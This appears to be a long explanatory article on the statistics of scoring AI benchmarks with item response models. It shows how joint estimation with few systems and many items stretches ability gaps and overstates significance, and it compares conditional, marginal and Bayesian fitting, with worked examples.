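# How item response models can create false differences between AI systems

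## How item response models turn benchmark answers into ability scores

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models for scoring tests. Psychologists and educational testers developed it in the 1950s and 1960s, and large exams such as the GRE now rely on it. An IRT model uses a table of right and wrong answers to estimate every test-taker's ability and every question's difficulty at the same time. More complex versions also estimate how sharply each question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Researchers now apply the same models to AI benchmarks, where the test-takers are language models and agents.

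Two AI systems whose percentages of correct answers differ by only a few points may have very different ability scores, or rank in the opposite order. Sometimes the systems' answers justify this. In other cases the difference comes from the item response model, or from how someone fitted it, without support from the answers. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how ability scores are calculated.

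The raw material is a response matrix, with one row per AI system and one column per item, an item being a single benchmark question or prompt. A 1 stands for a correct or safe answer and a 0 for anything else. A toy version has four systems and five items:

| System | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60% |
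| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |

Systems A and B both score 60%, but A passed the three easiest items, while B missed one of those and passed item 5, which C, the strongest system, failed. B may have a skill that C lacks, B may have guessed, or the answer key for item 5 may be wrong. The percentage omits which items each system passed. Whether that omission loses information about ability depends on which item response model describes the answers.

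### One to four parameters per item

IRT places systems and items on one scale. Each system has an ability, θ, each item has a difficulty, b, and the probability of a correct answer, P, depends on the difference between them. In the one-parameter logistic model (1PL, also called the Rasch model), the logarithm of the odds of success, ln(P/(1−P)), equals θ − b and is measured in logits. A system whose ability is one logit above an item's difficulty has odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance, of answering it correctly.

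Each of the other common models adds one parameter per item to the model before it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, describes the versions with up to three parameters. The table shows the chance that systems of ability 0, 1 and 2 succeed on the same item, with difficulty b = 1, under each of the four models.

| Model | Chance of success, P | Parameter added | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
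|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1PL | 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))) | difficulty, b = 1 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 2PL | 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))) | discrimination, a = 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 3PL | c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))) | guessing floor, c = 0.25 | 34% | 62.5% | 91% |
| 4PL | c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))) | upper limit, d = 0.95 | 33% | 60% | 87% |

Discrimination (a) sets how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. An item with a = 2 separates the weakest of the three systems from the strongest much more sharply than one with a = 1. The guessing floor suits multiple-choice items, where a system that knows nothing still gets a four-option question right a quarter of the time. With a floor, difficulty (b) is the ability at which the chance of a correct answer is halfway between the floor and 1, instead of one half.

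Barton and Lord introduced the upper limit in 1981. *Gibbs-Slice Sampling Algorithm for Estimating the Four-Parameter Logistic Model* explains it as a way to allow for able examinees who fail easy items. A capable AI system that sometimes gets the answer format wrong would fit that description. According to *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model*, Barton and Lord rescored thousands of students with limits of 0.99 and 0.98 and found the changes in their scores too small to matter in practice.

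In the 1PL, the maximum-likelihood estimate of a system's ability is the θ at which the expected number of passes equals the observed number. The estimate depends only on the total number of passes, so A and B receive the same ability. Refitting a complete matrix with the 1PL can therefore change the spacing between systems on a leaderboard but never their order. In the 2PL, the estimate depends instead on a weighted total, in which each pass counts in proportion to the item's discrimination.

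Suppose the five toy items have difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 1, and discriminations 1, 1, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5. A's weighted total is 3.5 and B's is 2.5. Solving for θ gives 0.53 for A and −0.26 for B, a gap of 0.79 logits even though both systems answered the same percentage of items correctly. If item 5's discrimination were 1.5, A and B would tie, and if it were 2.5, B would lead. The order of A and B therefore depends on one item parameter, and four systems' answers to item 5 are too few to estimate that parameter well.

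### Counting the unknowns

Real matrices are larger, but an individual item's parameters can still be estimated from very little data. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted the 2PL to six safety benchmarks. One of them, Anthropic Red Team, is a set of adversarial dialogues written by people. Its data covered 77 systems on 1,000 items, or 77,000 answers. The 2PL has 2,000 item parameters and 77 abilities here, so there are about 37 answers per unknown.

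That average combines two very different amounts of data. The model estimates each ability from 1,000 answers, but it estimates each item's difficulty and discrimination together from only 77. If nearly every system passes an item, both estimates depend on a few failures. Adding items does not improve the item estimates, because each new item brings 77 more answers and two more parameters to estimate. For SafetyBench, a multiple-choice benchmark in the same study, 29 systems answered 11,435 items, so the model estimates each item's two parameters from 29 answers.

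Educational testing data usually have the opposite shape, with many people and few items. Briggs's *Item Parameter Estimation via JMLE* works through two typical datasets, one with 1,000 people answering five items from a law school admission test and the other with 1,500 students answering 31 mathematics items. In the mathematics data, each item's two parameters are estimated from 1,500 answers, while each student's ability is estimated from only 31. The item parameters are therefore much more precise than the individual scores, and the methods that testers have developed over the decades are mostly ways to keep errors in the scores from distorting the item parameters.

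An AI leaderboard reports abilities, and the item parameters are estimated only to obtain them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, analysed item-level results of 66 systems on 567 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 72 systems on 1,000 questions from its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Those sizes are ordinary for the field, but they differ from human testing in having few systems and many items. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out another difference: the abilities of AI systems may be skewed or clustered, whereas the standard tools were developed for large populations of people.

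### Ways of fitting the model

Joint maximum likelihood, the most direct method, treats abilities and item parameters as fixed unknowns and finds the values that together make the observed answers most probable. In Briggs's walk-through, the computer estimates abilities as if the item parameters were known, recentres them, then estimates item parameters as if the abilities were known, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle. A system that passes every item has no finite ability estimate, because a higher θ always fits slightly better. Briggs's code assigns these perfect scores a θ of 4.

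Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* says that joint maximum likelihood works well in practice for benchmarks with more than 100 items. The reasoning is that a long test estimates each system's ability precisely, so errors in the ability estimates have little effect on the item parameter estimates. This reasoning does not apply to the ability estimates themselves when there are many items and only a few systems have answered each one. The model then has many item parameters and little data to estimate each, which can exaggerate the differences between the systems' estimated abilities.

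Conditional maximum likelihood uses each system's total score to estimate item difficulties without estimating abilities. For example, if a system passed exactly one of two items, the 1PL probability that it passed item 1 is e^(−b₁) / (e^(−b₁) + e^(−b₂)), which depends only on the item difficulties because the system's ability cancels out. The method requires the unweighted total to carry all the information about ability, so it does not work for the 2PL or 3PL.

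Marginal maximum likelihood works for all of these models. Briggs, in *Item Parameter Estimation via MMLE/EM*, describes it as averaging over a population of abilities instead of estimating each one. The analyst assumes a distribution of abilities, usually a normal curve, estimates the item parameters under that assumption, and then scores the individual test-takers. The assumption is easy to defend for 1,500 schoolchildren but much harder to check for 77 systems, many of which are successive versions from the same developers.

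Maximum a posteriori estimation adds priors, which are assumptions about which values are plausible before seeing any answers. A normal prior centred on zero amounts to a penalty on the square of each parameter, which pulls estimates towards zero and gives even a system with a perfect score a finite ability estimate. With few systems, priors on discrimination can also influence which items seem informative.

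A full Bayesian analysis estimates the whole range of plausible values, traditionally by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slow method of repeated random sampling. Variational inference instead approximates the exact answer with a simpler distribution that a computer can fit quickly. *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020) reports that variational inference ran orders of magnitude faster than the sampling methods with the same accuracy, which makes it appealing for benchmarks with thousands of items.

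Many AI studies fit item response models in two steps: they estimate the item parameters, then hold them fixed while estimating each system's ability. Spagliardi and colleagues used variational inference for the first step and maximum a posteriori estimation for the second. They adapted the procedure from *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025), which used Markov chain Monte Carlo to estimate the item parameters and also held them fixed. This is convenient because a new system needs only one new number, but the second step treats the item parameters as if they were exactly right.

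### Why the zero and the unit are conventions

The analyst has to choose where zero lies on the scale, because the answers alone don't determine it. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves every θ − b unchanged, and so every predicted probability too. Common choices are to set the average ability to zero, set one item's difficulty to zero, or centre a prior at zero. A θ of 0 usually means something like "average for the systems in this dataset", so the ability level it represents changes with the dataset.

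The unit of the ability scale is also arbitrary in the 2PL. A system with θ = 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering an item with b = 1 and a = 2. If we double all abilities and difficulties and halve all discriminations, the system has θ = 4, the item has b = 2 and a = 1, and the chance is still 88%. Analysts fix the unit by giving the abilities a standard deviation of 1, or by an equivalent rule. The 1PL needs a rule too. *On the Choice of the Item Response Model for Scaling PISA Data* notes, for international school tests, that one fixes either the common slope or the spread of abilities. Some authors also put a constant of 1.7 in front of a, which changes the numbers again.

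In the 2PL, the effect of one unit of ability also depends on the item. It multiplies the odds of success by 1.6 on an item with a = 0.5 and by 7.4 on an item with a = 2. If two systems are five units apart, we therefore can't tell how differently they will behave without knowing the items.

### Information and standard error

Item information measures how much one answer narrows down a system's ability. For the 2PL it is

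I(θ) = a²P(1 − P).

It peaks at a²/4 where θ = b, when the outcome is a coin flip, and falls towards zero when success or failure is nearly certain. If answers to different items are independent once ability is given, the information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability is one over the square root of the sum:

SE(θ) = 1 / √(Σ a²P(1 − P)).

If a system has an even chance of passing each of 100 items with a = 1, the total information is 25 and the standard error of its ability score is 0.2. A second system that passes 99% of the time on 100 such items has total information of 0.99 and a standard error of 1.0, which is five times as large even though it answered the same number of questions.

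If the ability estimates for two systems are independent, the squared standard error of the gap between them is the sum of their squared standard errors. In the toy example, A has a standard error of 0.89 and B has one of 0.91, so the gap has a standard error of 1.28. The gap itself was 0.79, which is too small to justify ranking A above B, even if the item parameters were known exactly.

The standard error formula treats every item's discrimination (a) and difficulty (b) as known, though they rarely are. Because the formula squares a, overstating all discriminations by 20%, with the probabilities unchanged, makes the standard errors a sixth too small. Maximum a posteriori estimation also counts the prior as information, so with the standard normal prior that Spagliardi and colleagues used, the standard error can never exceed 1, however little information the answers provide.

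### What evaluators gain

Evaluators use IRT despite these complications partly because a percentage score depends on which items a system answered. A system that passes half of a set of items with difficulty b = 1 has an ability of 1, while one that passes 73% of a set with b = −1 has an ability of 0. When difficulties are well estimated, IRT can compare systems that answered different questions, and here it ranks the system with the lower percentage higher.

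Evaluators can also use information to shorten tests, by picking the items that are most informative near a system's estimated ability. Hofmann and colleagues fitted 2PL models to results from 102 language models and used them to choose items for testing other systems during training. On MMLU, this method needed fifty times fewer items than random sampling, and its scores fluctuated less between training steps and better predicted a system's rank on a second benchmark for the same capability. The better prediction is strong evidence for the ability scores because it tests them against answers that weren't used to fit the models.

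Item response models can also help find questions that may be broken, such as those that strong systems fail and weak ones pass. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* describes an audit of nine benchmarks by Truong and colleagues, in which experts confirmed that up to 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid. The faults included wrong answer keys and a grader that did not accept "$7.00" for "7".

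### Three kinds of spurious difference

None of these uses guarantees that a gap between two systems is real. A difference is spurious if the item response model or its fitting produced it and the answers do not support it. Spurious differences can take three forms.

A stretched gap is an estimated difference in ability between systems that is larger than the true difference, measured in the same unit. The scores may rank the systems correctly but overstate how much better one is. Commonly suspected causes are a large number of item parameters and too few systems to estimate them from.

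An understated standard error doesn't change the gap between two systems' scores, but it makes the gap look more certain than it is. Frozen item parameters can cause this, and so can items that are near-copies of one another, because the formula counts each copy as new evidence. An evaluation can then report a significant difference between two systems because their intervals don't overlap, even though intervals of the correct width would.

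A change of rank is unsupported when the ability scores order two systems differently from their percentages, or break a tie, without a solid basis for the reweighting. A versus B is a small example. Some changes of rank are justified, for instance when the model correctly gives less weight to a mislabelled item. The test is whether the new order holds under a different reasonable prior or with a new set of systems, and whether it helps to predict answers that were not used to fit the model.

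A wider spread of abilities means better measurement only if the gaps between systems have grown relative to their standard errors, and only if those standard errors include the uncertainty of the item parameters. Spagliardi and colleagues describe the spread of θ among systems with nearly perfect safety scores as "additional resolution", but the spread alone is a poor guide to precision. The logit scale spreads out scores near 100%, and changing the unit can also widen the range. The rescaling from θ = 2 to θ = 4 above doubled every distance on the scale without a single new answer, but it also doubled the standard errors, so the ratio of gap to standard error stayed the same.

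## Two systems on the same questions: how estimating every question's difficulty doubles the gap

In 1948 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described how maximum likelihood can give a wrong answer no matter how much data an analyst collects. This can happen when each new batch of data adds a new unknown, which they called an incidental parameter. Suppose a laboratory weighs each of thousands of parcels twice to learn how much its scale's readings vary. Maximum likelihood estimates each parcel's unknown true weight as the midpoint of its two readings. If the readings differ by D, each lies D/2 from the midpoint, so the estimated variance is the average of D²/4. But D² averages twice the true variance, so the estimate is about half the true variance. Weighing more parcels makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

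With T readings per parcel, the estimate averages (T − 1)/T of the true variance. Greene (2004), in *The behaviour of the maximum likelihood estimator of limited dependent variable models*, notes that Neyman and Scott showed this for only one model. In Greene's simulations of other models, some estimates were biased upward, some downward, and some hardly at all, so the bias has to be calculated separately for each model. In the 1PL, a benchmark's item difficulties are the incidental parameters, because every new item adds one. Estimating them jointly with the abilities exaggerates the gaps between systems, and with only two systems it doubles the gap.

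### Deriving the factor of two

The worked examples below are original calculations, but the factor of two is a classical result. Let g be the true gap in ability between systems A and B. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, so we can put it halfway between them, which gives A an ability of g/2 and B −g/2.

Items that both systems pass do not affect the estimate of g, because joint maximum likelihood can make such an item infinitely easy, and both answers then have probability 1 whatever the gap is. Items that both fail drop out in the same way. That leaves the split items, which exactly one system passes. Suppose A alone passes u items and B alone passes v.

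For an item of difficulty b, the 1PL gives these probabilities:

P(A passes, B fails) = e^(g/2 − b) / D

P(B passes, A fails) = e^(−g/2 − b) / D

where D = (1 + e^(g/2 − b))(1 + e^(−g/2 − b)) in both lines. The first probability is e^g times the second, and b has disappeared from the ratio. Given that exactly one system passed, the chance that it was A is therefore

q = e^g / (1 + e^g),

whether the item was easy or hard. Conditional likelihood uses only this chance. The likelihood of the split items is q^u (1 − q)^v, which is largest when q = u/(u + v), so the estimated gap is

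g = ln(u/v).

Joint maximum likelihood estimates the difficulty of every split item as well. Dividing through by e^(−b), we can write the probability that A alone passes as

e^(g/2) / (e^b + e^(−b) + e^(g/2) + e^(−g/2)).

The probability that B alone passes has the same denominator. The only part that depends on b is e^b + e^(−b), which is smallest at b = 0. Joint maximum likelihood therefore places every split item exactly halfway between the two systems. At that difficulty A passes with probability

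p = e^(g/2) / (1 + e^(g/2)),

and B fails with the same probability p. An item that A alone passes contributes p × p to the likelihood, and an item that B alone passes contributes (1 − p) × (1 − p). The full likelihood is p^(2u) (1 − p)^(2v), which is largest when p = u/(u + v). This looks like the conditional answer, but p depends on half the gap. So g/2 = ln(u/v), and

g = 2 ln(u/v).

Once we know that exactly one system passed a split item, the only thing left to learn from it is which one. If A passed, joint estimation counts that result twice, as a success for A and as a separate failure for B.

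Psychometricians know this result from the reverse case, a test with two items and many test-takers. The 1PL depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the algebra is the same when systems and items are swapped. Wright and Douglas, in *Best Procedures For Sample-Free Item Analysis*, state that with two items the joint difficulty estimates are exactly twice the conditional ones. Economists get the same result when they follow many people over two periods and give each person a separate intercept. Greene credits Andersen and Hsiao with showing that a logit model then overstates the effect of a yes-or-no variable by 100%. Here each item corresponds to a person, and the variable records whether the answer came from A or B.

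### A gap that crosses the significance threshold

Suppose two systems, A and B, answer a benchmark of 1,000 items. Both pass the same 800 items and fail the same 100. Of the remaining 100, A alone passes 57 and B alone passes 43, so A scores 85.7% and B scores 84.3%.

The conditional estimate of the gap is ln(57/43) = 0.28 logits. Each split item contributes information of 0.57 × 0.43 = 0.245, so the 100 split items contribute 24.5 in total, and the standard error is 1/√24.5 = 0.20. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives z = 1.40, below the usual threshold of 1.96.

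The joint estimate of the gap is 2 × 0.28 = 0.56 logits. Each system's ability is now estimated separately, with information of 24.5 and a standard error of 0.20, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.20² + 0.20²) = 0.29. Allowing for uncertainty in the difficulties doesn't change this standard error, because every split item lies exactly midway between the systems. The gap has doubled but its standard error has grown only by a factor of √2, so z rises to 1.97.

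A likelihood-ratio test compares the best-fitting gap with a gap of zero, at which each system is equally likely to be the one that passes. The conditional statistic is

2 × [57 ln(0.57/0.5) + 43 ln(0.43/0.5)] = 2 × (7.469 − 6.485) = 1.97.

In the joint likelihood every exponent is twice as large, so the statistic doubles to 3.93. The 5% threshold is 3.84.

| Quantity | Conditional | Joint |
|---|---|---|
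| Gap in logits | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Standard error | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| z | 1.40 | 1.97 |
| Likelihood-ratio statistic | 1.97 | 3.93 |
| p-value of that statistic | 0.16 | 0.047 |

We can check which column is right without any item response model. If A and B were equally able, each split item would be a coin toss. A hundred tosses of a fair coin give a result at least as uneven as 57 to 43 about 19% of the time, so this result doesn't justify calling either system better.

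The joint fit also does not match the data. It gives A a 57% chance and B a 43% chance of passing each of the 100 items, independently of one another. With those chances, only about 51 of the items would be split, and A would win 64% of those. But all 100 were split, because only split items entered the calculation, and A won 57%. *On the Relationships Between Sum Score Based Estimation and Joint Maximum Likelihood*, by Del Pino, San Martín and colleagues, traces the bias to the same failure to account for how the data were grouped. In a school test, joint maximum likelihood gives the same estimates as a model in which everyone with the same total has the same ability, and that model ignores the luck that put people in one score group instead of another. Here items take the place of people, so each group consists of items that the same number of systems passed.

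### More items do not help, but more systems do

Suppose the benchmark grows to 10,000 items and the split items divide in the same proportion, 570 to 430. Each new item adds two answers and one more difficulty to estimate, so the joint gap is still 0.56. Its standard error falls to 0.09, giving a 95% interval of 0.39 to 0.74. If the true gap is 0.28, this interval excludes it. Jansen, van den Wollenberg and Wierda make the same point about school tests in *Correcting Unconditional Parameter Estimates in the Rasch Model for Inconsistency*, where each additional person tested adds another unknown ability.

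Adding systems is different, because each item's difficulty then rests on more answers. Suppose r of N systems pass an item, and the systems differ only slightly in ability. Write p for r/N, and measure each ability θ from the average of the N systems. Joint estimation chooses the difficulty that reproduces r passes, and then gives a system a chance of about

p + p(1 − p)θ.

Given that exactly r systems passed, the correct chance is about

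p + p(1 − p)θ × N/(N − 1).

The extra factor arises because the number of passes is fixed, so a pass for one system leaves fewer for the others. Joint estimation omits this factor, so it can reproduce the observed passes only by making the abilities N/(N − 1) times too large. The standard errors grow by a factor of only √(N/(N − 1)), so z is too large by the same factor.

The table shows how fast the problem shrinks. The third column gives the share of tests at the nominal 5% level that would report a difference between equally able systems when there are many items. The last column comes from Greene's simulations of a logit model with 1,000 groups, each with its own intercept. Each group corresponds to an item, and the observations in the group correspond to the systems' answers to that item.

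| Systems (N) | Stretch, N/(N − 1) | False alarms at the 5% level | Greene's average estimate of a coefficient of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 17% | 2.02 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 11% | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 8% | 1.38 |
| 8 | 1.14 | 7% | 1.22 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 6% | 1.16 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 6% | 1.07 |

Greene's averages are somewhat higher than N/(N − 1), which is exact only for small effects, but they follow the same pattern. Raising the number of groups from 100 to 1,000 did not reduce the bias. Another simulation study, *Bias in Conditional and Unconditional Fixed Effects Logit Estimation*, found negligible bias with 16 or more observations per group.

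The estimates can therefore be corrected by multiplying them by (N − 1)/N. This is the classical correction for test length, with the number of systems in place of the number of items. Del Pino and colleagues attribute the classical version to a 1980 book by Andersen. In artificial tests of 20 to 80 items, Wright and Douglas found that joint estimation overstated the spread of difficulties by about 1/(L − 1) on average, where L is the number of items. Multiplying the estimates by (L − 1)/L removes that excess.

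With more than two items, the correction is only approximate. Jansen and colleagues showed that Wright and Douglas's result depended on difficulties being spread symmetrically around their average. In a companion simulation study, *Consistency of Rasch model parameter estimation*, van den Wollenberg, Wierda and Jansen (1988) found that the bias varies with the distribution of the item parameters and concluded that correcting for it is practically impossible. Suppose one AI system is two logits above two others of equal ability. The formula predicts an estimated gap of 3.0 logits, but joint estimation gives 3.4 if exactly one of the three systems passes each informative item and 2.6 if exactly two do. The same three systems would therefore look further apart on a hard benchmark than on an easy one.

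The dispute matters little in practice for longer tests. Wright (1988), in *The Efficacy of Unconditional [Joint] Maximum Likelihood Bias Correction*, replied that even by his critics' figures the remaining error practically disappears above ten items. Most published benchmark analyses have more than ten systems. In a 1PL, the stretch would be about 4% with the 29 systems in Spagliardi and colleagues' SafetyBench data, and just over 1% with the 77 systems in their Anthropic Red Team data. The stretch is therefore a serious risk in comparisons of two or three systems, or of a handful of versions of one system, but in the 1PL it can't account for large gaps on a leaderboard with dozens of entries.

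*Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (Peng, Qu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the general theorem behind this to Haberman, who proved in 1977 that joint estimates in the 1PL are consistent, meaning that they converge on the true values, when the numbers of test-takers and items both grow without limit. If either number stays fixed, the estimates are not consistent. The paper extends the proof to data in which each person answers only a small random share of the items, provided that the two numbers grow in proportion and that abilities and difficulties stay within a bounded range. A benchmark that adds thousands of items while testing the same few systems doesn't meet the first condition. Items that nearly every system passes make the second harder to meet, because their difficulties lie far below the systems' abilities.

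### Is a uniform stretch harmless?

Wright's reply also defends joint estimation more broadly. He argued that the bias leaves the relative positions of the items unchanged and so does not affect how anyone interprets the scale. *JMLE is inconsistent!*, a page from the manual of Winsteps, a program that uses joint maximum likelihood, likewise calls the inconsistency "almost irrelevant for practical purposes". It mentions that two items one logit apart are estimated to be two logits apart, and recommends dividing by two.

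The defence is correct about rank order, because the 1PL ranks systems by their total scores under either method. Anyone who wants only a ranking can ignore the stretch, but a table of percentages would give the same ranking.

Doubling the gap exaggerates A's advantage over B. On an item that B has an even chance of passing, a gap of 0.28 gives A a 57% chance, while a gap of 0.56 gives A a 64% chance. A buyer who used the second figure to decide whether A was worth a higher price would expect twice the advantage. The stretch also depends on the number of systems, which distorts comparisons between leaderboards. If a leaderboard grows from 5 systems to 50, the stretch falls from about 1.25 to 1.02, and two systems whose answers haven't changed appear to move 18% closer together.

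The defence also fails for significance claims, because joint estimation raised z from 1.40 to 1.97 and a change of unit would have left it the same. For the same reason, dividing the gap and its standard error by two isn't a full repair. It turns 0.56 ± 0.29 into 0.28 ± 0.14, which corrects the gap but leaves z at 1.97. The correct standard error is 0.20, the joint one divided by √2. Schumann (2022) offers a theoretical explanation for a similar finding in economics, where confidence regions based on few observations per group performed much better when a correction repaired both the slope of the log-likelihood, which determines the estimate, and its curvature, which determines the standard error.

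Another page of the Winsteps manual, *Estimation bias correction*, says that the bias is usually smaller than the standard error. The bias in the example above is smaller (0.28, against a standard error of 0.29), but it was still enough to turn an inconclusive comparison into a significant one.

These defences come from educational testing, where the stretch matters less because it mainly affects the item difficulties. Wright and Douglas found that, in tests of the usual design, random errors of up to one logit in the difficulties changed people's estimated abilities by less than 0.1. A benchmark has more questions than test-takers, the reverse of an educational test, so the stretch affects the published abilities.

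### Conditional and marginal likelihood

Conditional likelihood extends to any number of systems. If only one of three systems passes an item, the chance that it was A is

e^(θ_A) / (e^(θ_A) + e^(θ_B) + e^(θ_C)),

with no difficulty in the formula. For an item that two systems pass, the calculation runs over the three possible pairs. With N systems it runs over every set of the right size, and a computer then finds the abilities that make the observed sets most probable. Software written for school tests usually conditions on each person's total and estimates the items, so an analyst with few systems needs to transpose the response matrix first.

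The method assumes that all items have equal discrimination, as in the 1PL, but assumes nothing about how the difficulties are distributed. Near-copies among the items make its standard errors too small, as they do under joint estimation.

A simpler method is to compare systems two at a time. In *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model*, Yang and Ma (2024) randomly pair each person's answers to different items and keep the pairs with one right and one wrong answer. The person's ability cancels out of each of these pairs, as the item's difficulty did above. No answer appears in more than one pair, which keeps the comparisons independent. The method also works when most answers are missing, which causes numerical problems for conditional likelihood. With the roles of people and items swapped, it would pair two systems' answers to the same item.

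Marginal likelihood can average over difficulties as it averages over abilities in a school test, so the analyst estimates a mean and a spread instead of a thousand separate values. With two systems, this gives the conditional answer again, an estimated gap of ln(57/43) = 0.28, if the assumed distribution can also reproduce the 800 items that both systems passed and the 100 that both failed. The answers match because, at any single difficulty, the chance that A alone passes is e^g times the chance that B alone passes, and this ratio stays the same after averaging over any distribution of difficulties.

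Marginal estimates can be biased too if the assumed distribution has the wrong shape, particularly when systems have answered different items. Yang and Ma call this reliance on a good prior the method's drawback. But the distribution does not have to be normal. Follmann proved that for a test of m true-or-false items, allowing any bounded distribution of ability is equivalent to allowing one with at most (m + 2)/2 distinct values. The analyst can estimate those values from the data, and Follmann showed that the estimates are consistent when m is odd.

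Whether the software averages over abilities or difficulties matters more for benchmarks. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (Zeileis, 2024), which analyzes a university exam with 729 students and 13 questions, uses "marginal likelihood" to mean assuming a normal distribution for the students' abilities. That is the right choice for an exam, where each additional student adds another ability parameter. With five AI systems and 1,000 items, the same default averages over five abilities and still leaves 1,000 difficulties to estimate separately. Using marginal likelihood therefore doesn't necessarily deal with the incidental parameters, which in this case are the difficulties.

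The choice of estimation method matters much less when there are many systems and many questions. In the simulations in Robitzsch's *A Comparison of Estimation Methods for the Rasch Model*, variants of joint maximum likelihood were competitive with marginal likelihood.

### Free discriminations with few systems

With two systems, the 2PL has two item parameters for every two answers. Most analysts assume that discriminations can't be negative. Under that assumption, if A has the higher estimated ability in the earlier example of 57 and 43 split items, joint estimation can fit each of A's 57 items perfectly by placing the difficulty between the two systems' abilities and making the discrimination infinite. For each of B's 43 items, the best fit sets the discrimination to zero, which gives each system an even chance of answering correctly and the observed pair of answers a probability of 1/4.

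If the two systems were equal, all 100 items would have a probability of 1/4. The likelihood-ratio statistic in favour of A is therefore 2 × 57 × ln 4 = 158, compared with 1.97 for the conditional test in the 1PL. The same procedure also gives a statistic of 119 in favour of B being ahead rather than the systems being equal. Joint estimation in the 2PL can never conclude from split items that two systems are equally good.

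The answers also don't determine how large the gap is. If the discriminations are infinite, any gap above zero fits equally well. If the analyst caps the discriminations, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap widens, so the estimated gap is infinite. If discriminations can be negative, the model can fit every split item perfectly whichever system is ahead.

Adding a few more systems makes the problem less extreme but doesn't remove its cause. An item gets an infinite discrimination whenever every system that passed it ranks above every system that failed it. If two of five equally able systems pass an item, there are ten possible pairs of passers, so one such item in ten will match the fitted ranking by chance. The 2PL gives the matching items the most weight and gives items that contradict the ranking little or none. The reweighted totals then spread the systems further apart, which further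 raises the matching items' estimated discrimination. On an easy benchmark this can happen even with dozens of systems, because an item that only the lowest-ranked system fails always matches the ranking perfectly.

Conditional likelihood does not work for the 2PL, so analysts put a prior on the discriminations or average over both the discriminations and the difficulties. Either step keeps the estimates finite. But when only two or three systems have answered each item, the size of the gap depends largely on how much the analyst chose to let discrimination vary.

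## Simulated benchmarks with known abilities: what few systems and many questions do to the estimates

For two systems and the 1PL, algebra gives the error in an estimated gap. No simple formula gives it for dozens of systems with free discriminations and priors, and researchers can't measure it on real answers because they don't know the true abilities. They therefore run simulations in which they choose abilities and item parameters, generate random answers from them, fit the item response model to those answers, and compare the estimates with the chosen values.

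In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang and colleagues simulated benchmarks with known abilities under 18,000 conditions. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks and generated response matrices under three IRT models. They then compared four fitting methods: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural network. Classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Methods that scaled to large benchmarks could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few systems or when abilities were not normally distributed. An evaluator with ten thousand items and twenty systems may therefore have to use a fast method even though its results may be unreliable with so few systems.

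*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026), a study of AI coding agents, cites Jiang and colleagues' more specific warning that 30 test-takers are too few to recover item parameters well. Some real response matrices have 30 or fewer systems, including the SafetyBench data mentioned earlier. Stanford AIMS Lab lists one with 14 systems on the 812 tasks of WebArena, a test of web navigation.

Ability estimates can be accurate even when item estimates are poor. Each ability estimate draws on hundreds or thousands of items, so independent errors in their estimated difficulties largely cancel. Errors in estimated discrimination are a greater risk, because the fit gives extra weight to items that happen to match its own ranking of the systems.

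### Skewed and clustered abilities

In marginal maximum likelihood, an item's estimated difficulty depends on how many systems passed it and on the assumed distribution of abilities. If the assumed distribution has the wrong shape, the pass rate can give the wrong difficulty.

Suppose four fifths of the systems have an ability of −0.5 and the rest have an ability of 2. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, the same as in the standard normal curve that an analyst might assume. Under the 1PL, items with difficulties of −3, 0 and 3 have pass rates of 93.8%, 47.8% and 7.7%. An analyst who used the normal curve to convert each pass rate back into a difficulty would get −3.13, 0.11 and 2.87. Neighboring items are 3 logits apart, but the estimated gap is 3.2 logits between the easy and middle items and 2.8 between the middle and hard items.

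A full fit also uses the pattern of each system's answers across items. On a long test, this pattern shows each system's ability fairly precisely, which removes much of the error. *Robustness of marginal maximum likelihood estimation in the Rasch model* reports simulations in which the abilities were skewed but the analyst assumed a normal distribution. Marginal likelihood was less accurate than conditional likelihood, which makes no assumption about abilities. The loss of accuracy was not large, but it grew with the skew. Seong, in *Sensitivity of Marginal Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Item and Ability Parameters*, found that assuming the right distribution improved both item and ability estimates when the sample was large.

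Bock and Aitkin showed in 1981 how to estimate the ability distribution from the data instead of assuming its form. This works well for thousands of students, but thirty AI systems are only thirty points from which to estimate the distribution's shape. Adding one developer's latest family of systems could change the estimated shape.

Clustered abilities also cause a problem that a better assumption about the distribution can't solve. Suppose the systems form a strong group and a weak group with nothing in between. If every strong system passes an item and every weak system fails it, the item's difficulty could be anywhere between the two groups, and any steep enough curve fits almost perfectly. The estimated difficulty and discrimination then depend mainly on the prior. The estimated discrimination may be very high, even though the item doesn't show which strong system is best.

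### Four parameters from twelve answers

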